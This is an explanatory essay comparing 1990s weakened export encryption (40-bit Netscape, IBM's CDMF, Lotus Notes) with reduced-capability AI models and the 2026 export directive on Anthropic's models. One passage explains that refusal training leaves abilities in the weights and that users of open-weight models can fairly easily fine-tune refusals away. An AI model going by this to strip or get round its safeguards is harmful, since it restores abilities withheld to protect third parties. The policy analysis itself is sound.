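# Weakened export versions, from 40-bit encryption to reduced-capability AI models

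## What is a weakened export version, and why compare AI models with it?

An export version is a product that its maker has deliberately made weaker than the domestic one to get permission to sell it abroad. American software companies did this in the 1990s with encryption, the scrambling of data to keep it secret. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, offered its browser in two editions. The boxed edition for the United States and Canada could protect a connection with a 128-bit key, while the edition that anyone in the world could download was limited to 40-bit keys.

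AI companies now do something that looks similar. A company builds a model, judges some of its abilities too dangerous for general release, and offers the public a version with those abilities removed or blocked. According to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, Anthropic's Fable 5 is a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which the company had restricted to a small group of users because of cybersecurity fears.

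In June 2026 the US government, acting under export law, also ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would have to disable them for all customers to comply. Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, interpreted the order as applying the same doctrine that once treated showing cryptographic source code to a foreigner as an export.

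The parallel is loose. In the 1990s, a company could gain the right to export a product by weakening it. But the June order covered Fable 5, the reduced model, on the same terms as the full one. The outcome was closer to the 1990s arrangement. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) recounts that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

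### Keys and brute-force search

Encryption is a mathematical procedure that uses a secret number, called a key, to turn a message into apparent gibberish. Anyone who has the key can turn the gibberish back into the message. Computers store the key as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and the length of the string determines how many different keys are possible.

*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to a well-made combination lock on a safe. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism has to try one combination after another until the door opens. The equivalent attack on encryption is brute-force search, in which a computer tries key after key until one produces readable text.

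Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key is one of 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, and on average an attacker finds it after trying half of them. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possibilities, and 2^88 is a 27-digit number. The amount of computation needed to defeat a protection is its work factor. For encryption, key length sets only an upper bound on the work factor, because a flaw in the cipher may offer a shortcut. Blaze and colleagues warned that most cryptographers would think it rash to assume that no shortcut exists.

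The advertised key length can also mislead, because security depends on the effective key length, the number of bits an attacker must actually guess. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council expert committee's study of US encryption policy, describes a Danish product built on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher with a 56-bit key. The product made its key from eight typed characters. A user who typed only lower-case letters was choosing among 26^8 keys, about 209 billion, so an attacker had fewer than 38 bits to guess. That weakness came from carelessness, but IBM deliberately reduced the effective key length from 56 bits to 40 in CDMF, a modified form of DES.

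Blaze and colleagues worked out how long a search would take, on average, with the equipment of late 1995:

| Attacker's equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of off-the-shelf programmable chips | 12 minutes | about a year and a half |
| $300,000 of the same chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 of custom-made chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million of custom-made chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

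The keys in the right column are 16 bits longer than those in the left, so each time on the right is roughly 65,000 times the one on the left. These times are calculated, but a real attack had already shown that a 40-bit key could be broken. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered the 40-bit key that protected an order form sent to Netscape. It took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and Doligez remarked that many people had access to such machines. Blaze and colleagues concluded that 40-bit keys gave "virtually no protection" against brute force. They also pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, so there was no engineering reason to sell the weaker kind.

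### Why encryption counted as a munition

The reason was legal and dated back to the Second World War, which had shown how much a government could gain by reading its enemies' messages. For some years after the war, the market for cipher equipment was almost entirely military, and in 1954 the United States placed encryption on its Munitions List, beside weapons. Encryption stayed on the list even as civilian demand grew. Banks wanted it for wire transfers by the 1960s, and by the 1990s ordinary personal computer software included it.

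Which list a product was on made a great difference to the company exporting it. The State Department controlled exports of munitions. It could take as long as it liked over a licence and refuse one on very general grounds, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department kept a separate list for goods with both civilian and military uses, and its rules were far easier on exporters. It had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign firms already sold something equivalent, and courts could review its decisions. In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, agreed that mass-market software could move from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's if it used one of two named ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key.

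Officials hoped to protect signals intelligence, the interception and reading of foreign communications. The National Research Council committee, which had talked to senior officials, identified two purposes for the controls: to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world, and to let the government watch and influence what companies built. Companies had to explain a product to the government before they could export it. Delay was the realistic goal, since senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign traffic would shrink in the long run whatever they did.

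The committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the number most likely came from a political compromise. Many outside observers believed that the National Security Agency, which does the US government's codebreaking, would not allow the export of anything it could not easily read. The figures in the table make it plausible that the agency could break 40-bit encryption, but they also suggest that others could, since by 1995 a $400 chip on a card could find a 40-bit key in about five hours.

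The rules required the weakness to last. To qualify, a program had to prevent the user and any other program from altering the encryption mechanism or the size of its key. Usually only the compiled program moved to the easier list, while the source code, which a programmer can readily change, stayed on the Munitions List. The government even claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had an interface through which a buyer could add it. The committee called this capability "latent rather than manifest". Regulators thus treated an ability that the buyer could easily add as one that the product already had. Much of the argument over reduced AI models is about whether regulators should treat them the same way.

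### What someone can remove from an AI model

The AI models behind today's chatbots are networks of simple processing units, and a model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers over billions or trillions of examples until the network's output improves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which developers use to adapt it to a task such as legal drafting or to a language with few speakers. It costs far less, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. People who could never afford to build a model may therefore still be able to change one.

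Whether they get the chance depends on how the developer releases it. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can watch for misuse, add a separate filter that blocks risky requests, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and retrain it. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the interface, but only open release is irreversible. A hosting site can stop casual users by taking down its copy, but it can't remove the copies that others have already made.

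A 40-bit browser ran on the buyer's own computer, so its closest equivalent today is the open-weight model. The National Research Council committee observed that one program carried abroad could be used to make an unlimited number of perfect copies, and the same is true of a file of weights. Hosted access, which the provider can withdraw, has no close counterpart among the mass-market export versions of the 1990s, because a company could not recall a browser it had shipped on a disk.

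The word "reduced" also covers two different conditions. Suppose a user asks two models for a working attack on a piece of software, and neither gives one. The first cannot produce it because its developer kept the relevant material out of the training data, a practice known as data filtering. The second learned how to write the attack, but its developer then trained it to decline such requests. This refusal training leaves the ability in the weights. Someone fine-tuning the second model to produce the attack only has to undo the refusals, whereas the first model would have to be taught how to write it. Bengio and colleagues report that users of open-weight models can remove refusals and similar safeguards fairly easily, and that filtering holds up better but may also remove abilities that people want. Unlearning falls between the two methods. The developer tries to remove chosen knowledge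 from a model that already has it, and experiments are needed to tell whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach.

### The question in two parts

A model can remain without the ability that was removed from it, and the total amount of misuse may still not fall, because the people who wanted that ability may use another model.

A little arithmetic makes the relation plain. Let M be the misuse that would have passed through the full version. Let h be the share of it that the reduction really stops, after some users have found ways round. Let d be the share of the stopped misuse that carries on with another model or by another route, which is displacement. Then

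fall in total misuse = M × h × (1 − d).

In an invented example, a reduction stops 90 per cent of the misuse of a model, but 80 per cent of what it stops moves elsewhere, so total misuse falls by 18 per cent. Stopping all misuse of the model would raise that only to 20 per cent, while halving the share that moves elsewhere would raise it to 54 per cent. The formula is crude in at least two ways. It counts every act of misuse equally, though one serious attack may do more harm than a thousand petty frauds. It also leaves out who gets through, and the people skilled enough to restore a missing ability are probably also the ones who can most easily find a substitute.

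Policy analysts address the second part with the idea of "marginal risk", which Bengio and colleagues define as how much a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable model is free to download, withholding an ability from a new one may prevent very little. Weeraman criticizes the old encryption controls on similar grounds, arguing that strong encryption was already available abroad, so the rules bound only American vendors and their foreign customers. Bengio and colleagues also caution, however, that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each adds only a small one that seems acceptable.

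### Opposite aims

Any lesson carried from one case to the other has to account for a basic difference, which is that weak encryption left its own user less protected. A person who relied on a 40-bit key was exposed to the National Security Agency and equally to a competitor or a thief with a few hundred dollars to spend. Americans were exposed too. Far more of them used the downloadable Netscape browser than the stronger boxed version, because it was easier to get, and an American company writing to a foreign partner was only as safe as the weaker end of the connection. The same committee that described the controls wanted US policy to promote the widespread use of cryptography.

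A reduced-capability AI model restricts what its user can do, mainly to protect other people, such as the owners of computers that a more capable model might help attack. It also prevents the user from doing some useful work, because finding a flaw in software is the first step to either exploiting or repairing it.

So "break" means different things in the two cases. The US government wanted exported encryption to have a work factor low enough for its own agencies to break it, so when Doligez found that key in 1995, he exploited a weakness that was there by design, although it was not intended for him. The developer of a reduced AI model wants restoring a missing ability to take as much work as possible, so when someone restores one, the reduction itself has failed.

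For that reason, the 1990s are probably a better guide to the second part of the question than to the first. A 40-bit cipher has no equivalent of retraining, but buyers who cannot get what they want from one supplier have always been able to look for another. Demand still differs between the two cases. Most people who wanted strong encryption had honest reasons, so foreign firms could openly sell it to them, whereas few people openly shop for a model that will help them attack a hospital. But a great many people want a capable model for ordinary work, and a developer who releases open weights for them also makes the model available to the few who want it for attacks.

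## How did IBM's CDMF turn a 56-bit key into a 40-bit one?

In the early 1990s, US regulators generally allowed companies to export products that used DES to check that data had not changed, or to protect passwords and other keys. They did not allow the export of products that used it to keep data secret. IBM, which had invented DES, wanted a way to keep data secret that it could sell abroad, and in 1992 it developed the Commercial Data Masking Facility (CDMF).

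*Commercial data masking*, the patent by Elander, Holloway and colleagues that IBM received for CDMF in 1994, explains why IBM weakened the DES key instead of designing a new, weaker cipher. Developing and validating DES had taken the company 17 man-years. A few exportable ciphers already existed, but their makers kept the details secret, so buyers could not tell how much protection they were getting. By weakening only the key, IBM ran little risk of introducing an accidental flaw, and anyone could calculate how long a brute-force search would take.

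### The four steps

A DES key has 64 bits in eight bytes. The first seven bits of each byte are secret, for a total of 56. The eighth is a parity bit, which the cipher ignores but equipment can use to detect copying errors.

IBM's *Application for Registration of Cryptographic Algorithm* (1994) defines CDMF as a short procedure that takes a 56-bit key and produces another one. Two of its steps use DES, each with a fixed key that IBM published. These fixed keys are called A and B here.

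| Step | What happens to the key | Bits an attacker must guess afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set the eight parity bits to zero | 56 |
| 2 | Encrypt the result with DES under A, then combine the output with the input | 56 |
| 3 | Set 24 bits to zero | 40 |
| 4 | Encrypt the result with DES under B | 40 |

The program then uses the output of step 4 as an ordinary DES key to encrypt the message. If K is the original key and E_A(X) means "X encrypted with DES under A", the procedure is

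X1 = K with its parity bits zeroed

X2 = X1 XOR E_A(X1)

X3 = X2 with 24 bits zeroed

K′ = E_B(X3)

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) gives the fixed keys in hexadecimal as C408B0540BA1E0AE for A and EF2C041CE6382FE6 for B.

Step 1 does not reduce security, because DES ignores the parity bits. It ensures that machines that adjusted those bits and machines that did not would get the same result.

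All the weakening happens in step 3. Eight of the 24 bits it clears are in the parity positions, which step 2 has filled with new values. The other 16 are the first four bits of the first, third, fifth and seventh bytes. With s marking a bit that survives, each pair of bytes then looks like this:

0000sss0 sssssss0

Ten bits survive in each pair, and there are four pairs, so 40 bits remain.

Step 2 mixes the whole key before step 3 discards 16 bits, so every bit of the mixed key depends on all 56 original bits. The discarded bits therefore don't correspond to 16 particular bits of the user's key, and it hardly matters which positions IBM chose. The worked example in the patent instead clears 16 neighbouring bits near the end of the key, and Elander and colleagues remark that any subset would do.

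The procedure also doesn't store the lost bits anywhere. On average, 65,536 different starting keys lead to the same final key, and any of them would decrypt the message. Step 4 can't undo the loss, because 2^40 possible inputs can give at most 2^40 outputs. The final key looks like any other DES key, with no visible run of zeros, but it is always one of the same 1.1 trillion, out of the 72 quadrillion that DES allows.

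### The search

An attacker doesn't need the original key to read a message, and so can ignore the first two steps. The attacker encrypts each possible value of X3 under B, which is public, and tries the result on the message.

Trying all 2^40, or 1,099,511,627,776, values takes 12.7 days at a million trials a second. Trying all 2^56 DES keys at the same speed takes 65,536 times as long, or about 2,280 years. On average, a search finds the key in half the time. The $10,000 worth of chips that Blaze and colleagues priced in 1995 would have been several hundred times faster than a million trials a second.

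Each CDMF trial takes two DES operations, one to produce the candidate key and one to test it, while a trial against plain DES takes one. Doubling the work per trial slows the search as much as adding one bit to the key would. An attacker whose machine performs a million DES operations a second would need about 25 days to try all 2^40 CDMF keys.

### Why not simply zero 16 bits?

*Creating 40-Bit Keys for DES* (Hoffman and Housley, 1999), a draft circulated through the body that develops internet standards, described a much simpler method called DES-40. It sets 16 bits of a DES key to zero, then corrects the parity bits. CDMF clears the same 16 positions in step 3, but IBM added encryption before and after that step.

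The encryption in step 2 protects full-strength DES keys. IBM wanted CDMF and DES keys to have the same form and length so that its existing systems could generate and distribute both, but this meant an insider might feed a DES key to the weak service. If that service only zeroed 16 bits, the insider could have it encrypt a known text, then search the 2^40 possible shortened keys for the one it used. That would reveal 40 of the DES key's 56 bits, and finding the other 16 would take at most 65,536 more trials. At a million trials a second, the whole attack would take less than a fortnight, compared with 2,280 years to search every 56-bit key.

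Step 2 blocks this attack because it is a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. It encrypts the input under A and combines the output with the input, so a person would have to know the input already to separate the two. With encryption alone, anyone could decrypt the result, because A is public. An insider who finds the final key can still reverse step 4 and learn 40 bits of X2, but to recover the original key from those bits, the insider has to try the 2^56 possibilities, as in a direct attack on DES.

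IBM had considered tagging each key to show which service could use it, but thought this would complicate key management. Elander and colleagues conceded that a network with no full DES keys to protect could omit the one-way function.

Step 4 is meant to guard against a more speculative risk, that attackers might exploit the regular pattern of keys with zeros in fixed places. Encrypting these keys under B scatters them across the whole range of DES keys. Hoffman and Housley knew of no published work on whether the pattern gave attackers a shortcut, and thought any resulting loss of security would be minor compared with the weakness of a 40-bit key.

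Hoffman and Housley judged that the extra DES operation CDMF requires per trial "does not seem to warrant the additional complexity". They are right about brute-force search, since one bit of extra work makes little difference when a key is already easy to find. But their judgement leaves out how step 2 protects the original key. They knew that DES-40 put the original key at risk, and they described the same two-stage attack. Their solution was a rule that nobody should also use the 56-bit key behind a DES-40 key as a 56-bit key.

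A program that makes a fresh key for each message and never uses it for anything else can easily follow that rule, so CDMF offers it almost nothing extra. But IBM was designing for networks in which the same machines handled both strong and weak keys. On those networks, the rule would have worked only if every operator obeyed it, including the insider IBM was worried about.

### The strong cipher stayed in the machine

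In the systems that Elander and colleagues described, exported machines used CDMF only to encrypt data for secrecy. They still used full DES to manage keys, process bank customers' personal identification numbers and check data for changes. An exported machine could even receive its key under full-strength encryption, then weaken that key just before encrypting the message.

The patent proposes a single circuit for both 56-bit and 40-bit encryption. A signal of 1 would send the key through the weakening steps before it reached the DES engine, and a signal of 0 would send it straight there. IBM's S/390 mainframes were similarly configurable, with either CDMF alone or both DES and CDMF, according to IBM's *z/OS Cryptographic Services ICSF Application Programmer's Guide* (2014). IBM also described chips with the functions built in, where the configuration determined whether applications could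 use Triple-DES (a stronger form of DES), DES or 40-bit CDMF.

CDMF resembles refusal training more than data filtering, because the strong cipher was present and working, and the customer lacked only a permitted way to use it on private data. The resemblance does not extend to messages the machine had already encrypted with a 40-bit key. Restoring full DES would protect later messages, but the earlier ones would stay weak.

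### Connecting strong and weak systems

A multinational company might have full DES at its American headquarters and CDMF in a foreign office, and the two had to exchange data. IBM's main solution was to give the stronger machine both, so that it could use DES with other strong machines and CDMF with the foreign office. The owners had to decide when to allow the weaker connection, and any message sent over it had only 40-bit protection.

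Older machines had only DES and could not run the weakening steps. Elander and colleagues pointed out that these machines could still use the weakened keys, because CDMF produces a normal DES key. The exported machine could weaken the key and send the result, under strong encryption, to the older one. The older machine would then use it like any other key, and its format would not show that it had only 40 bits of strength. IBM's guide documents a service that does this conversion for systems with DES alone.

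IBM also meant CDMF for use outside its own machines. Johnson, Matyas and colleagues (1994), in *The Commercial Data Masking Facility (CDMF) data privacy algorithm*, published the design in IBM's research journal, and the company offered licences for the patent. Baldwin (1997), in *Algorithm Identifier for CDMF*, gave CDMF a standard label so that SET, a protocol for card payments, could use it for one type of message. IBM no longer supports CDMF, according to its programmers' guide.

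### 40-bit RC4 on the web

RC4, one of the two ciphers named in the 1992 agreement with the software publishers, needed no special procedure to weaken it because it accepts keys of different lengths. Yet Netscape gave it a 128-bit key even in the export version of its browser. In version 2 of SSL, Netscape's protocol for protecting web connections, the browser sent 88 bits of that key unencrypted and encrypted the other 40, so an eavesdropper had to search for only those 40 bits. Doligez attacked this arrangement in 1995.

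Hoffman and Housley warned that an attacker who expects a certain block of text in a message can encrypt it in advance under every 40-bit key, save the results and later look up the answer. SSL's 88 public bits protected against this because they changed from one connection to the next, so a table prepared for one was useless for another. They did not make any single search longer. CDMF's key procedure has no input that changes in this way, since A and B are the same for everybody.

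### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits for the government

The makers of Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared documents, tried to make its encryption weaker only against the US government. Ray Ozzie, president of Iris Associates, which developed Notes, presented the scheme at a security conference on 17 January 1996. The announcement, *Ozzie Outlines New Feature At RSA Data Security Conference* (1996), said that foreign customers would now get a key as strong as the 64-bit one in the North American edition, but that the US government would have exclusive access to 24 of the bits.

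*Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996) describes how the International Edition made its 64-bit keys easier for the US government to break. For each key, the software encrypted 24 bits with a public key the government had supplied and attached the result, called a Workfactor Reduction Field, to the encrypted data. Only the government had the private key needed to decrypt the field, so it had to search for only the remaining 40 bits. Everyone else had to search for all 64, which takes 16.8 million times as many trials. At a million trials a second, the government would need at most 12.7 days and anyone else up to 585,000 years.

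Keys that Notes used only to prove a user's identity had no such field, because the export rules restricted only encryption used for secrecy. Even the US government would have had to search the full 64-bit key space to break into a Notes system by eavesdropping.

An obvious way to cheat was to delete the field before sending the message. The receiving program could not decrypt the field, but it had the message key and the government's public key, so it could rebuild the field and compare the two. If the field was missing or wrong, the program would not decrypt the message. Cheating therefore required modifying the software at both ends, and Kaufman acknowledged that a software-only product could not prevent that.

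This check created a new risk. To rebuild the field, the recipient needed the random padding that the sender had mixed with the 24 bits. The sender had to encrypt that padding before sending it, because an eavesdropper who could read it could try all 2^24 possible values of the 24 bits, see which one produced the field, and then search the remaining 40 bits as the government would.

Iris presented the scheme as a stopgap. "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution," Ozzie told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) reprinted. The scheme protected foreign customers from thieves and competitors far better than CDMF did. But that protection depended on the US government keeping its private key secret, since anyone who obtained a copy would have only 40 bits left to search.

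## Did 40-bit export versions keep strong encryption out of foreign hands?

The 40-bit export versions kept strong encryption out of the software that most foreign customers bought, at least for some years, but people willing to look for it could still get it. The benefit to US intelligence agencies is harder to judge, because they keep the best evidence secret and nobody collected much of the rest.

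### How the limit rose and then disappeared

Under the 1992 agreement, a company could move a 40-bit product out of the State Department's control by passing a simple test. The department sent the company some data and a random key, and the company encrypted the data with its product and sent back the result. If the result was correct, the product qualified automatically. *Export Controls*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1996 study, notes that the detailed conditions never appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its regulations. The State Department printed them in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

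The limit mainly affected ordinary foreign firms and individuals who bought software off the shelf. Banks and, in most cases, foreign subsidiaries of American companies could get stronger encryption. The limit sometimes affected Americans too. One multinational told the committee about a break-in at a customer support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, and the export rules had hindered installing the software there.

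From 1993 the government tried to allow longer keys in exchange for guaranteed access to encrypted data. It first promoted an 80-bit cipher with built-in government access, but few people adopted it. In August 1995 it proposed to let companies export 64-bit software if someone other than the user held a copy of the keys. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and allowed exports of 56-bit products for two years. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, a manufacturer could export these products only if it submitted a plan to develop and market products with key recovery, which lets a third party obtain the key.

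Moving encryption export controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department did not make exporting much easier. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that the officials who had handled encryption at State moved to Commerce too. In September 1998, a subcommittee of outside advisers to the Commerce Department complained that routine approvals, which had taken less than a week on average in 1995, now often took 90 days and involved separate reviews by the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA).

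The administration relaxed the rules for 56-bit products that same month, before its window had closed. By then customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits, and Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late". A year later the government stopped using key length as its main test. On 16 September 1999, after a bill to free encryption exports had passed five House committees, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would rewrite the regulations itself.

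The new rules, issued on 14 January 2000, let companies sell retail products abroad, largely regardless of key length, after a single review that was supposed to take at most 30 days. The government kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over products for protecting large communications networks, which Diffie and Landau describe as the primary target of American interception. In July 2000, after European ministers had agreed to end controls among themselves and their close partners, the United States dropped the licence requirement for exports to the European Union and several other countries.

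### What it took to find a key

Between 1995 and 1998, several people outside government searched for keys in public to show how much protection the permitted lengths gave.

| Result | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 | one graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
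| February 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | 3,500 computers | 13 days |
| October 1997 | 56-bit RC5 | volunteers' computers across the internet | about 250 days |
| 1998 | 56-bit DES | a purpose-built machine costing about $250,000 | 56 hours |

In the first result, Doligez broke the encryption of a Netscape session. In the second, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a single computer that tried more than 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every possible key.

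RSA Data Security, the company behind RC2 and RC4, ran the later tests as prize contests. Goldberg (1997) announced the answer to the 40-bit contest in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* on the day the contest opened. The hidden message read "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, had used idle machines on the university's network to try 100 billion keys an hour. Trying every 40-bit key at that rate would take about 11 hours, and he found the right one in roughly a third of that time.

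Goldberg's equipment was not exceptional. Clayton, who kept a list of public searches for keys, records that a group organized from Zurich over the internet needed only a few more minutes to find the same key. The Zurich group later won the 48-bit contest. RSA's announcement, passed on by Farber (1997) in *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key in RSA Data*, gave the group's top speed as 1.5 trillion keys an hour.

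The 56-bit search took far longer, 250 days. The New York Times (1997) suggested that a company could feel secure using such a key to hide its quarterly earnings for a day, though the owner of the Coca-Cola formula would want a longer one. In 1998, less than a year later, a civil liberties group called the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine to search for DES keys and found one in 56 hours. The Commerce Department's advisers wrote that the feat had "entirely discredited DES as a serious security tool for valuable secrets". They adopted that finding in the same month that the government relaxed its rules for 56-bit exports.

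Blaze and colleagues had predicted as much in 1996. Besides the search times, they calculated what each key would cost an attacker who kept the equipment busy for three years, and how long a key would have to be to resist each kind of attacker in late 1995:

| Attacker | Budget | Cost of a 40-bit key | Cost of a 56-bit key | Key length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | $400 | 8 cents | $5,000 | 50 bits |
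| Small business | $10,000 | 8 cents | $5,000 | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.1 cent | $38 | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.1 cent | $38 | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.1 cent | $38 | 75 bits |

The costs in the last three rows assume custom-made chips. Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

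The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the controls, had supported the meeting that led to their report. Some of their figures also look too optimistic about what an attacker could do. They expected $300,000 of custom chips to find a DES key in three hours on average, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine, at a similar price, took nearly 19 times as long. Their low estimate of what an attacker would need to break a 40-bit key held up well, though. They estimated that a hacker with borrowed computer time would take about a week, and Goldberg did it in an afternoon.

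Even weak encryption could hinder the NSA's surveillance, though the agency could surely break 40-bit keys. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption itself marks them as interesting. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic were encrypted, however weakly, the equipment could no longer sort it, and the messages would fill the interceptor's disks. By Blaze and colleagues' figures, a $300 million machine could find about 5,000 40-bit keys a second, which is plenty for an investigation but too few for the world's telephone calls, faxes and email. The agency was therefore best off if most people used no encryption.

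### Strong encryption from other suppliers

Foreign customers who didn't want 40-bit keys could buy encryption products made outside the United States, and by the late 1990s there were many. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 such products in 35 countries, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. (This is Lance Hoffman of George Washington University, not the Hoffman who described DES-40.) At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. Britain led with 139 products, followed by Germany with 104, and the newcomers included Estonia, Iceland and South Korea.

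Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this work, and two of the five researchers worked for a company that sold security software. Their count therefore deserves close scrutiny. They spent about three weeks on the update and relied mostly on web searches, so they probably missed products. But a long list of products is weak evidence of how many people used them. The Commerce Department's advisers, who thought the controls were hurting American industry, warned that counting foreign products alone did not accurately measure the harm.

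Some of the products were also poor. The National Research Council committee read the brochures and manuals that the surveyors had collected for an earlier version of the survey, and found a British product that accepted a single-character key and an Israeli one with a "super-password" known to the vendor. At that time, the surveyors had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products they listed. But American products were not clearly better. The committee cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who took less than two hours to get into files protected by four of eight popular American programs. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American quality to be about equal on average.

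The strongest evidence of displacement comes from individual companies. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, got into internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in an exported Netscape or Microsoft browser. By September 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The advisers thought the real danger for American industry was that a foreign company could use strong encryption to win a customer and then sell that customer everything else.

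Other foreign companies used the export rules in their sales pitches. JCP, a British firm, called exportable American tools "crippled", and Cybernetica in Estonia promised "long keys and no backdoors". Hoffman and colleagues also describe a January 1999 letter in which India's defence research organization told another government body that exported American encryption was too weak to rely on. The other body replied that it might require Indian financial institutions to buy their security software domestically.

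American companies also helped to build up their foreign competitors. The rules stopped American companies from exporting strong encryption, but a foreign partner could combine its own encryption with an American application and sell the result. According to the advisers, such arrangements were legally risky but not in themselves illegal, and they benefited encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. RSA announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund research by Chinese scientists that might produce stronger encryption than RSA could easily export.

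One free alternative was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Philip Zimmermann, the American programmer who wrote it, said that people should not use it outside the United States. Then someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where anyone in the world with a connection could get a copy. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then PGP was one of the most widely used systems for secure email on the internet. MIT Press also published its source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not object.

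Users of exported browsers could also get strong encryption. Fortify, a free add-on, restored the international edition of Netscape to full strength. Brokat and the Irish-British company Baltimore Technologies sold products that gave 128-bit protection to people with 40-bit browsers. The 1992 rule against such changes bound the American manufacturer but not a programmer abroad who wrote an add-on.

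These cases make it hard to believe that the limit kept strong encryption from a foreign bank, a competent programmer or a hostile government. The National Research Council committee reached the same conclusion about major powers, which used their own practically unbreakable ciphers. It also thought the countries US intelligence cared about most were the least likely to hesitate to pirate American software.

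### How much business American companies lost

When an American firm could not supply strong encryption and a foreign customer bought it from a foreign firm instead, the American firm lost a sale and the customer still got the encryption. The committee heard of one such case, in which a US bank wanted to use encryption in a branch in China. The State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. Reliable totals for lost sales would therefore be good evidence of how often foreign encryption replaced American encryption, but nobody produced any.

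Most estimates of lost sales came from the industry. The Software Publishers Association, which had negotiated the 1992 agreement, cited a survey that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million. Ray Ozzie, whose company wrote Lotus Notes, told Congress that year on behalf of the Business Software Alliance that $6 billion to $9 billion of American revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project, another industry group, estimated that by 2000 companies might lose $3 billion to $6 billion a year in sales of encryption products, and $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of the computer systems that went with them.

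These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. The lowest covers losses that companies knew about, while the others cover revenue that companies might lose. It is also unclear how much of a sale to count. People bought Lotus Notes to work together on documents, not to encrypt them, but if weak encryption put a customer off, Lotus lost the whole sale. A customer who chose a foreign supplier might also have done so because it was cheaper. Some customers never invited an American company to bid, and no one could say for certain why.

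National security officials told the committee that the industry's figures were considerably overstated and that they approved nearly all export applications. Companies replied that the approval rate was high because officials had informally warned them not to apply for anything that would be rejected. Both statements could be true, and if so, the approval rate was a poor measure of how restrictive the policy was.

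Companies wanted the rules changed, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their losses, but some also had a reason to keep quiet. Several told the committee in confidence that they feared criticism would count against their next licence application or lose them business with the Department of Defense. When the Commerce Department and the NSA asked companies how the controls had affected them, far fewer replied than the government had expected.

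The National Research Council's committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum and expected the figure to grow. That was enough to matter to the affected companies, but the committee did not think it was enough to decide the policy.

### The case that the controls worked

Defenders of the controls could accept almost all of this. They wanted to keep the use of strong encryption from becoming routine, and a few thousand determined users mattered little to that aim. The committee, using PGP as its example, observed that two copies of a good encryption program abroad did not threaten national security but that 20 million might.

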